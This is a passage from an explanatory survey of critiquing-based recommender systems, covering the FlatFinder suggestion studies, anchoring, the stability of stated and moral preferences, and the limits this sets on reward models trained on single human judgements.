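The first hybrid combined dynamic critiquing with example critiquing. Chen found that people using both made more accurate choices, felt that choosing took less effort, and were more willing to use the tool again than people who had only the system's suggestions. The hybrid puts more on the screen, but the extra tool is optional. Someone who wants a lighter laptop and doesn't mind paying more can ask for exactly that, instead of checking the suggestions in cycle after cycle in the hope that the combination appears.

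The second hybrid improved the suggestions. Dynamic critiquing builds its menu without using the person's stated preferences, so it can offer "lower resolution and cheaper" to a photographer who has never shown any interest in saving money. Chen and Pu's preference-based method also looks for recurring combinations, but it uses those preferences to compare the products. Each menu entry describes a group of products, such as those with a lower price and longer battery life but a slightly slower processor. The method also favours entries that differ from one another.

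Chen and Pu first tested this in a simulation based on 54 records of real users. They measured how often each method's suggestions matched the critique a person had intended to make, and how often the person's final choice was among the products that fit the suggestion. The preference-based method did better on both measures than three older methods. They then recruited 44 people to compare it with a system whose suggestions came from the catalogue alone. Participants could also compose their own critiques.

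People used a suggestion in 54% of cycles with the preference-based method and 23% with the method that ignored their preferences. Otherwise they composed their own critiques, which is slower. This helps explain why people finished in about a third less time with the preference-based method (4.07 minutes instead of 5.98). In this comparison, the experimenters decided which kind of suggestions people got, so the result is better evidence that good suggestions save effort than the fall from 29 cycles to 6.

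The suggestions may still not have matched what people wanted. A person may accept a suggestion because it is close enough and writing a better one takes more effort. Suggestions can also prompt preferences that people would not otherwise have stated. Both effects raise the take-up rate and make the method look more successful.

Confidence did not differ between the two systems in the 44-person study. This is mildly reassuring, since people who felt rushed by the suggestions would presumably have been less sure of their choice. But confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. At one stage of another experiment in Chen's thesis, 28 people looking for a flat reported average confidence of 69%, but only 18% of them had picked what turned out to be their target option.

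### What people trade for less effort

Research on decision-making gives reason to expect that easier tools won't always lead to better choices. Chen draws on Payne, Bettman and Johnson, who describe people as choosing between strategies that differ in accuracy and effort. The thorough strategy is to calculate a weighted sum for every option, as in multi-attribute utility theory. For the seven student flats and their four attributes, this means considering 28 values.

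Elimination by aspects takes less effort. A person applies one requirement at a time and drops every option that fails it. The student who wants a cheap, unfurnished flat near the university might first drop the furnished ones, which leaves four. Dropping those more than 10 minutes away leaves two, and she takes the cheaper one. That is option 4, her target option, and she has looked at only 13 values. But if she starts by dropping everything above 500 francs, the only options left are two furnished rooms. Whether the strategy works depends on which requirement she applies first, and she won't necessarily notice whether it has worked.

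A session of unit critiques looks much like elimination by aspects, because the person considers one attribute at a time and removes options at each step. Example critiquing makes people say what they would give up, which is closer to the thorough strategy. Chen notes that people tend to avoid explicit trade-offs because they find them emotionally and intellectually hard. Someone who accepts a longer walk for a lower rent, for example, has to admit that the ideal flat doesn't exist. A tool that requires such trade-offs may therefore get better information but drive some people away.

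People notice effort at once, but they may learn only months later that the laptop they chose has too weak a battery, and may never learn that a better one was three rows further down. Older studies that Chen cites found that some people use a decision aid to make equally good decisions with less work, rather than to make better ones. A designer who sees sessions get shorter can't tell from this whether the tool has become better at finding things or people have become content with less.

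The critiquing experiments found different relationships between effort and benefit. People chose better with seven-item example critiquing than with dynamic critiquing, and took the same time. Preference-based suggestions saved people time and left them no less confident, though confidence can't show whether they chose equally well. The icons of Zhang and colleagues reduced reading but may encourage people to count attributes instead of weighing them. In all these cases, people wanted more than accuracy. Chen lists two further aims that research has identified in human decisions: avoiding unpleasant feelings and making a choice that is easy to justify. A shopper who takes the cheapest adequate laptop after two cycles may be sensibly pursuing these aims, but a measure based on the target option would count her choice as a failure if she later preferred another laptop.

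It is hard to say how far these results extend to ordinary shoppers, because the groups were small and the volunteers came largely from universities and their surroundings. In a sample of 36, an accuracy of 47% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. The gap between 86% and 47% is much larger than chance would produce, but the gap between 47% and 53% amounts to two people. The follow-up therefore rules out that example critiquing has an advantage as large as the original one, but it could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction.

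Students and researchers are used to screens full of attributes and probably find it easier than most people to fill in a form about trade-offs. This would make the tools that require the most work look better than they are. Chen tested the final hybrid on people from both Asian and Western backgrounds and found it effective in both groups, which addresses the concern about the sample's cultural background but not its familiarity with such interfaces.

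The stakes were also low, since participants looked for a product they would be willing to buy but didn't buy it. Someone about to spend a month's income on a laptop might put up with many more cycles than a volunteer, and someone browsing on a phone at lunch might put up with fewer. The experiments give a fair idea of which designs take less work under the same conditions. They are much weaker evidence of how much work people would put in if the choice were real, which determines how many critiques a system gets to learn from.

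## How the options shown affect which preferences people state

People can only critique what they see, so a system's choice of options affects what it can learn about them. Someone who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life may see only laptops that weigh about three kilograms. She might well pay a little more for a lighter one, but nothing on the screen shows that lighter ones exist, so she doesn't mention weight and the system doesn't learn that she cares about it.

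### Why people leave preferences unstated

Viappiani and Faltings report in *Implementing Example-based Tools for Preference-based Search* that stating a preference takes two selections and two clicks in FlatFinder, their group's search tool for student housing. Viappiani and colleagues assume that people make this effort only when they expect it to improve the results. For that, they have to see options that differ in the relevant way, including at least one flat they could accept that isn't already at the top of the list. A student who sees an affordable studio close to the university has a reason to mention distance. If the only nearby flat costs twice her budget, mentioning distance won't help her.

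People may also settle on one attribute and neglect the rest. In *Increasing User Decision Accuracy using Suggestions*, Pu, Viappiani and Faltings describe the prominence effect, a tendency to favour options that are better on only one or a few attributes. Someone who judges laptops by price may not think about weight until they see two similarly priced machines that differ in weight.

*The Lookahead Principle for Preference Elicitation* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) analyzes 100 logs of people using FlatFinder to see what prompts them to state preferences. In 79% of cases, when a person stated a preference, at least one flat on the screen already satisfied it, fully or partly. For example, people asked for an unfurnished flat after seeing one.

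The 79% figure needs a baseline before it can count as strong support. FlatFinder showed six flats at a time. If a quarter of all flats satisfy some preference, six flats picked at random will include at least one that satisfies it 82% of the time. So 79% could arise even if seeing the flats did not prompt anyone to state a preference. Viappiani and Faltings also give a lower figure, 55%, for the logs of one of the group's user studies. A better test is to vary which options people see and count the preferences they state.

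### Picking options that will prompt a preference

Designers call an option a suggestion when the system shows it to prompt new preferences rather than because it is the best match so far. The Automated Travel Assistant suggested extreme options, and other systems suggested options that differed from one another as much as possible. Viappiani and colleagues use an example catalogue of seven flats to show why neither approach works well. In the example, a student has asked only for a low rent, so the system shows her option 1, a furnished room for 400 francs, 17 minutes from the university. She would also like an unfurnished place within 10 minutes of the university, but hasn't said so.

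The closest flat is option 6, two minutes away. It is furnished and costs 700 francs, so it gives her the impression that living close by is expensive. The flat most different from option 1 is option 5, an unfurnished apartment 32 minutes away for 650 francs. But option 3 is also an unfurnished apartment, and it is cheaper and closer, so option 5 gives her a misleading idea of what an unfurnished place costs.

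Viappiani and colleagues propose the look-ahead principle instead. A good suggestion is an option that is not the best under the preferences stated so far, but would probably become one of the best if the person added another preference. They make this precise using dominance. One flat dominates another if it is at least as good on every stated preference and better on at least one. A flat that no other flat dominates is Pareto-optimal, so a sensible person could pick it, depending on how they weigh their preferences. A dominated flat becomes Pareto-optimal when the person adds a preference on which it beats every flat that dominates it, and on which it is at least as good as any flat that tied with it on every stated preference.

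The simplest way to apply the principle is to suggest the flats with the fewest dominators. In the example this puts option 2 first, a furnished room like option 1 that costs 100 francs more and is 15 minutes further away. Hardly anyone would want it. The probabilistic strategy looks more closely at what each flat has to offer. For option 4, an unfurnished studio five minutes away at 600 francs, it works like this:

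1. The program lists the flats that dominate option 4. With only rent on record, these are the cheaper flats, options 1 and 2.
2. For each attribute the student hasn't mentioned, it estimates the chance that a preference about it would favour option 4 over both of these. They are furnished and option 4 is not, so the chance for furnishing is 1/2. They are both rooms, and a studio is one of three types, so the chance for type is 1/3.
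3. Distance takes one more step. Option 4 is 12 minutes closer than option 1, the nearer of the two, and distances in the catalogue span 30 minutes. If the student has a limit in mind that could fall anywhere in that span, it falls between the two flats with a chance of 12/30, or 0.4. The program halves this to 0.2 because she might want to live further away.
4. It assumes a chance of 0.5 that she has any preference about a given attribute, and combines the numbers into the chance that at least one new preference would make option 4 Pareto-optimal:

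1 − (1 − 0.5 × 1/3) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) × (1 − 0.5 × 1/2) = 0.44

The same calculation for the other flats gives:

| Option | Dominated by | Type | Distance | Furnishing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: room, 500 francs, 32 min, furnished | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 3: apartment, 600 francs, 14 min, unfurnished | 1, 2 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 4: studio, 600 francs, 5 min, unfurnished | 1, 2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
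| 5: apartment, 650 francs, 32 min, unfurnished | 1 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6: studio, 700 francs, 2 min, furnished | 1 to 5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 7: apartment, 800 francs, 7 min, unfurnished | 1 to 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Viappiani and colleagues use 0.5 for type in their own version of the table, which raises the scores of options 3 and 4 slightly and leaves the ranking the same.)

Option 4 comes first, and it happens to be the student's target option. When there is room for several suggestions, the program adds them one at a time, each time picking the flat that most increases the chance that at least one in the set will become Pareto-optimal. On a database of 187 student flats, Viappiani and Faltings found that half of the suggestions already ranked in the top 16% under the preferences stated so far.

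Viappiani and colleagues tested the strategy on simulated users. They gave each user nine preferences, told the program one of them, and counted how many of the others the user stated. With a catalogue of 200 options, users stated more than 90% when the probabilistic strategy chose the suggestions, compared with 54% for diverse options, 22% for extreme ones and 5% for options picked at random. But the simulated users were programmed to follow the look-ahead principle, so they stated a preference whenever it would make a suggested option the best one. The simulations show that the strategy works well if people behave this way, which only a study with people can check.

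### The FlatFinder studies

FlatFinder used real listings from a university's housing database and let people state preferences on 10 attributes, including rent, type of kitchen and distance to the town centre. The plain version showed the six flats that best matched the person's stated preferences. The other version showed the three best matches and three suggestions. Showing six flats in both versions matters because the number of items shown can itself affect accuracy, as Chen's experiments with one item and seven suggest. *Interaction design guidelines on critiquing-based recommender systems* also reports better decisions when people could choose which of several items to critique than when they saw only one, particularly in the first cycle.

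In *Stimulating Preference Expression using Suggestions*, Viappiani, Faltings and colleagues ran a supervised trial in which 54 students and university staff used a search tool, half with suggestions and half without. People added an average of 2.09 preferences to their initial ones with suggestions and 0.62 without, over about the same number of interaction cycles. Fifteen people who had searched without suggestions then searched again with them, and about three quarters changed their choice. Nobody searched twice without suggestions, so it is unclear how many would have changed their choice anyway.

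The group then put FlatFinder online in the winter of 2004–2005 and alternated between the versions with and without suggestions for students looking for housing. In the logs of 63 active users, people added an average of 1.46 preferences with suggestions and 0.64 without. They had started with similar numbers of preferences (2.23 and 2.39) and went through about three cycles in both versions. This is good evidence that the flats on the screen affect how many preferences people state, because the users were really looking for housing and nobody was watching them.

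It doesn't show that the additional preferences were accurate. Viappiani and colleagues argue that they probably were, since FlatFinder never forced anyone to answer a question. But people can volunteer a preference because they noticed something on the screen, and find a day later that they don't much care about it.

The third study therefore measured decision accuracy. Forty people, mostly undergraduates, searched with one version and picked a flat, then searched with the other version and could pick a better one. Finally, they reviewed all 100 flats and said whether their first choice, their second choice or some other flat was really the best. One group started with the plain version and the other with suggestions:

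| Order | Accuracy after first search | Accuracy after second search |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version, then suggestions | 45% | 80% |
| Suggestions, then plain version | 72% | 67% |

Viappiani and colleagues advertise a gain of up to 78%. This is a relative figure, as the share of people who found their target option rose from 45% to 80%, or 35 percentage points. The gain is also measured between a first search and a second one by the same people, who by then knew the catalogue better and already had a flat to compare others with.

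The other group's accuracy fell slightly after its second search, which is some evidence that a second search alone isn't enough to improve people's choices. But its members had already done well with their first search and had less room to improve. The study had no comparison group that used the plain version twice.

Comparing only the first searches avoids the problem, because nobody had used FlatFinder before. Accuracy was then 45% without suggestions and 72% with them. With groups of about 20, a gap this large would come up by chance roughly one time in nine, so the suggestions probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The suggestions didn't slow people down, as the first search took an average of 7 minutes 39 seconds with them and 8 minutes 9 seconds without.

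### Did people choose better because they said more?

The suggestions are meant to get people to state more preferences, which should make the preference model more complete and help the system find better flats. The 40-person study partly supports this. People stated an average of 5.8 preferences with suggestions and 4.8 without. Among those who missed their target in the first search, 83% of the people who stated more preferences the second time then found it, compared with 45% of the rest. However, only about 16 people had missed their target, so each percentage is based on a few cases. Viappiani and colleagues also acknowledge that people who state more preferences may simply know more about flats.

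They also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, here the number of preferences stated. The result was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The study therefore doesn't establish that people chose better because they stated more preferences, though with 40 people it could easily have missed a real effect. Viappiani and colleagues suggest that people may have stated better preferences as well as more of them.

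In the worked example, the program's first suggestion is the flat the student wants most. If she accepts it without saying more, the system will have found her a flat without learning that she cares about furniture or distance. This doesn't matter to someone who just wants a flat, but it is a serious problem for a designer who wants to reuse the preference model later, because accurate choices don't show that the model is accurate.

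### Asking before people have seen anything

Most search sites have users enter their preferences in a form before seeing any options. *Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) compared form-filling with two versions of an example-critiquing tool. Example critiquing achieved almost three times the decision accuracy and took slightly more effort. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so at most slightly more than a third of the form's users found their target option.

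One explanation is that forms lead people to state means objectives, which stand in for what they really want, as when the student asked for an "apartment" but wanted "unfurnished". Viappiani and colleagues give another example, a buyer who wants a well-made product. If the form has a field for manufacturer but none for quality, the buyer picks a brand with a good reputation. The system will then pass over a well-made product from a company the buyer has never heard of.

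A stand-in preference depends on a belief about what is available. The student's belief is nearly right, since all three apartments in the catalogue are unfurnished, but option 4, the studio she would like best, is unfurnished too. She can't learn this from the form before she answers. If she sees option 4 first, she can ask for "unfurnished" directly.

FlatFinder let people state preferences on any attribute in any order and skip attributes they had no view on, so nobody had to invent an answer about the type of flat.

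People can still state means objectives when they critique. A student who rejects a flat as "too far from the centre" may really want a quiet street with a supermarket, and believe that only the centre has one. The accuracy figures also can't show how much of the form's failure came from means objectives, because critiquing also lets people see the catalogue and correct themselves several times. Either might improve accuracy even among people who never state a means objective.

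### Anchoring on the first options

Showing people options before asking what they want can bias their answers, because judgements tend to stay close to a starting point. Psychologists call this anchoring. Viappiani and colleagues give the example of a laptop buyer who sees only three-kilogram machines. She compares them with one another, finds that they all weigh about the same, and looks for improvements in other respects. They liken this to a climber in fog who always steps upwards and so stops at the first summit, which may not be the highest.

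The laptop buyer is an illustration, and the FlatFinder studies test anchoring only indirectly. People who saw six similar best matches added few preferences, and more than half of those who started with the plain version missed their target. Anchoring would produce both results, but so would not knowing what else the catalogue contained. A buyer who simply didn't know about lighter laptops would ask for one after seeing a single example, whereas an anchored buyer would keep judging weight against three kilograms and might think 2.7 is light.

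A direct test would randomly assign people to see expensive or cheap flats first, then show everyone the same range of flats and compare the rent limits they set. None of the FlatFinder studies did this. They varied whether people saw suggestions, so they show that the display affects how many preferences people state, but not whether it raises or lowers their limits.

Some systems produce a kind of anchoring regardless of the user's psychology. Incremental critiquing turns "cheaper" into a fixed price limit, so a person who wants to spend about $200 may get a recorded limit of $300 or $500, depending on which camera the system showed first.

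Suggestions show people a wider range of options, but people also judge other options against them. The program picks suggestions by estimating which unstated preferences are likely, and in the user studies it assigned equal probability to a preference on any attribute. If the flats it picks differ mainly in furnishing, people will probably say more about furnishing than about kitchens. This matters most if people form some of their preferences while choosing, because the suggestions could then create preferences as well as reveal them.

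### Higher rents

In the 40-person study, people chose flats with an average rent of 570 francs when they were shown suggestions and 532 francs when they weren't, a difference of about 7%. Viappiani and colleagues took the higher rents as a sign of satisfaction, reasoning that people would pay more only if the flat suited them better in other ways. A sceptic could say that the suggestions persuaded people to spend more.

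Broken down by group, the figures support neither reading very well:

| Order | Average rent after first search | Average rent after second search |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version, then suggestions | 587 francs | 613 francs |
| Suggestions, then plain version | 527 francs | 477 francs |

Within each group, people chose more expensive flats with suggestions than without, although the difference in the second group could easily be due to chance. But in the first searches, people who saw suggestions chose flats that were 60 francs cheaper than those chosen by people who didn't, and more of them found their target option. Judging these choices by rent would therefore favor the version without suggestions. The groups were small, and one may have had wealthier people.

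Viappiani and colleagues explain the pattern partly by anchoring. They think people who began with the plain version failed to find a good flat, settled for a fairly expensive one, got used to that price, and were then willing to pay even more for features they discovered through the suggestions. This undercuts the study's use of rent as a measure of satisfaction, because what people would pay then depends on what they saw first.

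The way the program picks suggestions could also raise the average rent of the flats people choose. Once someone has asked for a low rent, the best matches are mostly cheap flats. A suggestion has to be worse than some other flat on the stated preferences, so it is often more expensive. In the example, the student sees a room at 400 francs and a suggested studio at 600. If people take even a few of the suggestions, the average goes up, whether or not they chose well.

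People's opinions of their choices are better evidence than the prices they paid. Of the 20 people who started with the plain version, 10 switched to another flat when they got suggestions, and 8 of those 10 said the new one was better. In the other group, 10 people also switched when they moved to the plain version, but 6 of them said the new flat was only as good as the old one. The first group's 80% accuracy also means that most of its members stood by their choice after looking through all 100 flats. This makes it likely that the suggestions mostly helped people find flats they preferred.

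The catalogue review doesn't rule out influence, because everyone had already seen suggestions by then. If the suggestions had taught someone to care about a private bathroom, she would have judged all 100 flats with that in mind and confirmed her choice. Detecting this would require a group that reviewed the whole catalogue without seeing any suggestions. If that group chose the same kinds of flats at the same rents, the suggestions would only have helped people find what they were going to prefer anyway.

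## Whether stated preferences stay the same

A recommender with a preference model keeps using what people told it earlier, which only works if they would still say the same thing. But someone who gives a different answer the second time hasn't necessarily changed their mind, and how the system should use the new answer depends on why it differs.

### Four reasons for a different answer

Suppose the student looking for a flat gives a rent limit of 600 francs on Monday and 650 on Thursday. She may have no exact limit and just name a figure that seems about right each time. The difference is then random noise, and the average of several answers would describe her better than the latest one.

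She may instead have learned from the listings that nothing near the university costs less than 620 francs. She based her first limit on a wrong guess about the catalogue and corrected it with the second. A system should then drop the first figure, although she still wants the same things from a flat.

Or she may have known the prices all along, but when she had to choose between a cheap flat half an hour's walk away and a more expensive one nearby, she found that she minded the walk more than paying an extra 50 francs. She still wants low rent, but she now gives it less weight relative to distance.

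Finally, her taste may have changed. If she had spent the year between the two answers in a noisy shared house, she might now pay extra to live alone. Both answers would have been right when she gave them, so the system should follow the newer one.

A log with only the two figures is consistent with all four explanations. More answers would help distinguish noise from a correction, because noise goes up and down while a correction should last. To tell a correction from a change of weights, a researcher also needs to know which flats she saw between the two figures and what she believed about prices beforehand.

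### Trade-offs that everyone had to make

The best-known evidence from critiquing systems comes from a study that Pu and Chen first published in 2005. As Chen describes it, 28 people searched a catalogue of 100 flats with six attributes. They first picked a favourite with the critiquing function switched off. The experimenters then gave each person four trade-off tasks starting from that flat. Two were simple, such as finding a cheaper flat that was worse on only one other attribute. The other two allowed up to two attributes to get worse, for example to save 100 francs. The experimenters fitted the tasks to each person's first choice so that a solution always existed. Participants then chose the best flat from among their first favourite and those they had found in the tasks, and stated their preferences again. At the end they reviewed all 100 flats.

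Five people (18%) kept their first choice to the end. Another 16 switched to a flat from the trade-off tasks and still preferred it after the full review, so 75% in total had found their target option. Ten of those 16 found theirs through the simple trade-offs.

The stated preferences changed too:

| | Before the trade-offs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of preferences (out of 6) | 5.25 | 5.5 |
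| Certainty about preferences (−5 to 5) | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Confidence in the choice | 69% | 77% |

Every participant changed at least one acceptable value or weight, and most did so for two or more attributes. The rise in the number of preferences was not statistically significant. Chen suggests that participants knew the market for flats well and had strong preferences from the start. They also had few preferences left to add, since they had already used over five of the catalogue's six attributes on average.

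Everyone changed something, but random variation alone could produce nearly the same result. People stated 5.25 preferences on average, each with a value and a weight, so they gave about 10.5 answers. If each answer had a 30% chance of changing at random, about 98% of people would change at least one. Chen reports the effect as highly significant, but the test compares it with no change at all, and people can't be expected to repeat ten settings perfectly. The study needed a group who stated their preferences twice with nothing in between.

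The study also had no group that searched twice without critiquing, so some participants might have found a better flat just by searching again. However, the FlatFinder group that searched again without suggestions did no better.

The final question may also have favoured the second choice. The experimenters asked people whether they still thought the flat they had just picked was the best, and saying yes takes less effort than searching through 100 flats for a better one. Someone who switched flats during the trade-offs and then kept the new choice out of inertia would count as a failure of the first search and a success of the second.

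Even so, inertia and a second look alone are unlikely to explain an improvement from 5 people to 21. It is much less clear what kind of change caused it. Each task showed people flats they had probably not considered, which would correct wrong beliefs about the catalogue, and made them give something up, which could change their weights. The average weight hardly changed (6.52 before and 6.78 after). This could be because some attributes gained importance while others lost it, but random changes would also cancel out. Showing a second group the same flats without asking for any trade-offs would separate the two explanations.

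Since the tasks were compulsory, the study also can't show how many people would make such comparisons on their own. A shopper who presses "cheaper" twice and leaves may stop before her stated preferences would have changed.

### Rating the same film twice

Film ratings are better for measuring noise, because the film stays the same and the rater doesn't have to search for anything. *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) described a system that collected film ratings by email. By the time of the analysis, 291 people had given more than 55,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. The system predicted each person's ratings from those of people with similar taste. One of the researchers' basic questions was how reliable the ratings were, because no program can exactly predict a rating that the person wouldn't repeat.

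A decade later, *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2004) noted that many new algorithms missed people's film ratings by an average of about 0.73 points on a five-point scale, and that older algorithms did about as well when properly tuned. It suggested that the field might be approaching a "magic barrier" set by the natural variability of the ratings, and cited Hill and colleagues in support. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, which reports a study in a commercial film community, defines the barrier as the lowest error any algorithm can be expected to reach.

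A rough estimate of the barrier needs only the gap between two ratings of the same film by the same person. Researchers who had people rate films more than once found root-mean-square gaps of between 0.56 and 0.82 stars on a five-star scale. (This measure squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.) Both ratings contain noise. If their errors are independent and equally large, the error in each is the gap divided by √2, or between 0.39 and 0.58 stars. A program that knew exactly what each person thought of each film would still mispredict a single rating by about that much.

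The algorithms of 2004 had probably not reached the limit set by noise. Their root-mean-square error was at least 0.73, since it is never smaller than the average error. These figures come from different groups of people and sets of films, but they suggest that noise accounted for much of the remaining error, though not all of it.

Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009), in *Rate it again*, proposed having users re-rate items to clean up the data before an algorithm learns from it. This treats the difference between two ratings as noise, which is reasonable over a short interval. Over a longer one, the user's opinion may have changed. If someone loved a film at 15 and finds it silly at 25, the average of the two ratings may represent an opinion they never held.

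### How fast tastes change

Psychologists have measured some changes in taste directly. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) collects experiments that resemble what recommender users go through. In one, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products with different proportions, and each additional showing raised their rating of those proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, which is known as the mere-exposure effect. When the pictures drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the rise was only 0.03 points.

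Other experiments found the opposite. Students who chose a sticker and put it on an everyday object were 4.5 points less happy with it three days later, on a 100-point scale. Listeners were 15 points less happy with a song after one minute than after ten seconds. This is hedonic adaptation, in which pleasure returns towards its usual level. Such adaptation is not quite a change of preference, because someone who tires of a song after a minute may well choose it again tomorrow.

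The fall for songs is about as large as the noise in a single film rating, which by the estimate above is 10% to 15% of the scale's range. The other effects are much smaller, at 4.5% of the range for the stickers and about 3% for each extra showing of a picture. A system can't detect changes that small from two answers by one person. It would need many answers, or many people who had been through the same thing. The experiments on stickers, songs and pictures covered days at most. The comparison might look quite different over a year, because changes in one direction can add up while noise averages out.

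### Asking the same moral question ten times

People who build AI systems also ask members of the public for moral judgements, and usually ask each person once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether asking once is enough by questioning people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each question, participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, based on features such as the years of life each would gain and their time on the waiting list. Each session had 60 of these comparisons, including six that were repeated in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the features so that participants would be less likely to recognise the repeated comparisons.

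Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of a person's answers to a comparison that match their most common answer. In the larger of their two studies, which analysed 52 people, average stability was at least 99% for each of three one-sided comparisons and between 86% and 88% for three controversial ones. Only five people answered all six comparisons the same way every time.

This measure makes people look more consistent than an ordinary retest would. Someone with 86% stability gives an answer that differs from their usual one 14% of the time. But if a researcher picks two of their answers at random, they conflict whenever exactly one differs from the usual answer, which happens 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time.

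Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the controversial comparisons, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (in one case, 13.7 seconds on average instead of 9.1). Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used those weights to score the patients. Answers tended to be less stable when the two patients' scores were closer (the correlation between score gap and stability was 0.43). So people mostly waver when their priorities nearly balance. They may be indifferent in those cases, and their underlying view could be steady even though their answers change.

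One of the study's results understates how much more people agree with themselves across sessions than with one another. Statistical models trained on separate sessions from the same person agreed on 80% of all possible comparisons, while models of different people agreed on 73%. But each single-session model learned from only about 60 choices, while the models of different people learned from all of each person's sessions. With less data, the single-session models would disagree more even if the person had been entirely consistent. Models trained on separate sessions of answers generated from a fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time, so much of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from the method.

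*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, looked for changes that were not just noise. It analysed 404 people who completed at least three of up to five sessions. Each of the six repeated comparisons appeared twice per session. On average, between 6% and 20% of a person's answers differed from their usual one, depending on the comparison. The rates were lowest for comparisons in which seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Someone who flipped a coin each time would differ from their most frequent answer 34% of the time on average, over the six showings of a comparison in three sessions.

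Keswani and colleagues also trained a separate model on each of a person's sessions and checked how well those models agreed. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew. Noise alone wouldn't cause this, because two noisy sessions should agree equally well whether they are a day or a week apart. The correlation between time gap and agreement was weak (−0.12), so most people's views probably changed little in two weeks, but some of the change was real.

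The steadier participants tended to rely more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, which would make their early answers the better guide, or may have worked out what they thought, which would make the later ones better. Because the choices look the same in both cases, they conclude that researchers also need people's reasons. Written critiques could supply some of them. For example, "I stopped counting the drinking because it seemed unfair" gives a reason for a change of mind that researchers couldn't learn from a switch from patient A to patient B. This experiment doesn't show whether people report such reasons accurately.

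Instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on individual participants, using the same kind of comparison formula as a reward model. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both their answers and their session models than for those who were stable in both. Part of this difference is true by definition, because an inconsistent person is hard to predict. But in three of four tests, the unstable group's error rate also rose as more questions passed since training, which noise alone would not explain.

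Both studies lost many participants. In the larger one, about two thirds of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed fewer than three sessions, and they may have been less consistent than those who stayed. The participants were members of the public making decisions about hypothetical patients, and doctors deciding about real patients might be more or less consistent.

### The limit on learning from one answer

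When people give different answers to the same question, this limits how accurate even the best model can appear. Suppose 100 people each compare the same two options. Sixty lean towards A and 40 towards B, and everyone gives the answer they lean towards 86% of the time, as in the controversial kidney comparisons. A researcher trains a model on one answer from each person, then tests it by asking everyone again.

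A model can match at most 86% of the new answers, even if it has every person's lean right, because the other 14% are departures from those leans. One answer per person doesn't establish their lean with certainty, so a model that predicts everyone will repeat their recorded answer matches 0.86² + 0.14² = 76%. The majority of three answers from each person gives the right lean 95% of the time, which raises the match to 82%. A model that always predicts A matches 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14 = 57%.

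| What the model uses | Match with a new answer |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the group | 57% |
| One earlier answer from each person | 76% |
| The majority of three earlier answers from each person | 82% |
| Each person's true lean | 86% |

A model can also learn about a person from their answers to other questions, and so get closer to 86% without repeating any questions. It still can't exceed 86% when it is tested on single answers. The limit depends on the questions, and would be about 99% for the one-sided kidney comparisons. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close comparisons reveal the most about where a person draws the line, but people answer them least consistently.

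The standard reward model formula allows for inconsistency, since it predicts probabilities instead of fixed answers. A person who picks A 86% of the time has a score gap of about 1.8 between the two options. But the group as a whole chooses A 57% of the time, so a reward model trained on the pooled answers learns a gap of about 0.3. It would learn the same gap from 100 people who were all nearly indifferent. If each person answers a single comparison once, nobody can distinguish a divided group from an unsure one. A developer would want to treat them differently, because a divided group might be better served by different answers for different people, while an unsure group would probably be content with either.

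The 86% figure comes from choices between kidney patients, so applying it to people who compare chatbot answers is an inference. Two long answers differ in many more ways than two patients described by five features, so a reader may notice something new the second time and correct their first choice, which would add to the changes caused by noise. But when one answer is plainly wrong, evaluators who spot the mistake should be as consistent as people were on the one-sided comparisons.

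Critiques need a different test of consistency. A student who sees the same flat twice may say "cheaper" the first time and "closer" the second, and mean both. Counting this as a change of preference would exaggerate how unstable her preferences are. Her critiques conflict only if she asks for opposite things, such as a lower rent one day and a higher one the next, or if she would now give up a saving that she previously preferred to a closer flat. To find out, an experimenter would have to offer her a choice between cheaper flats and closer ones repeatedly.

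## Whether people discover their preferences or form them during the interaction

Even if the student gave the same answer every time the system asked, it would still be unclear where the answer came from. She may have wanted a short walk to the university long before she opened the site, or she may have formed the wish when she saw the word "closer" in a menu. The difference hardly matters for finding her a flat, but it matters to anyone trying to learn her values from her critiques, because in the second case the critiques partly reflect the menu's design.

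### Two accounts of where a preference comes from

On one account, critiquing reveals a preference the person already had. Before the student sees the first screen, there is already a flat she would like best if she knew them all well, even if she couldn't name it. A poor tool may measure her preference badly, for example by hiding the flats that would remind her to consider distance, but it doesn't change the preference. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, trace this view to economics, which treats choices as signs of underlying needs and wants.

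On the other account, people form their preferences during the task. The psychologist Paul Slovic defended this view, as did Payne, Bettman and Johnson. The student arrives with likes, memories and aims, but these don't settle how many francs a ten-minute shorter walk is worth to her. She works that out when she has to answer, and the wording of the question and the flats on the screen affect her answer. A different tool might have led her to a different answer, and neither would be the true one.

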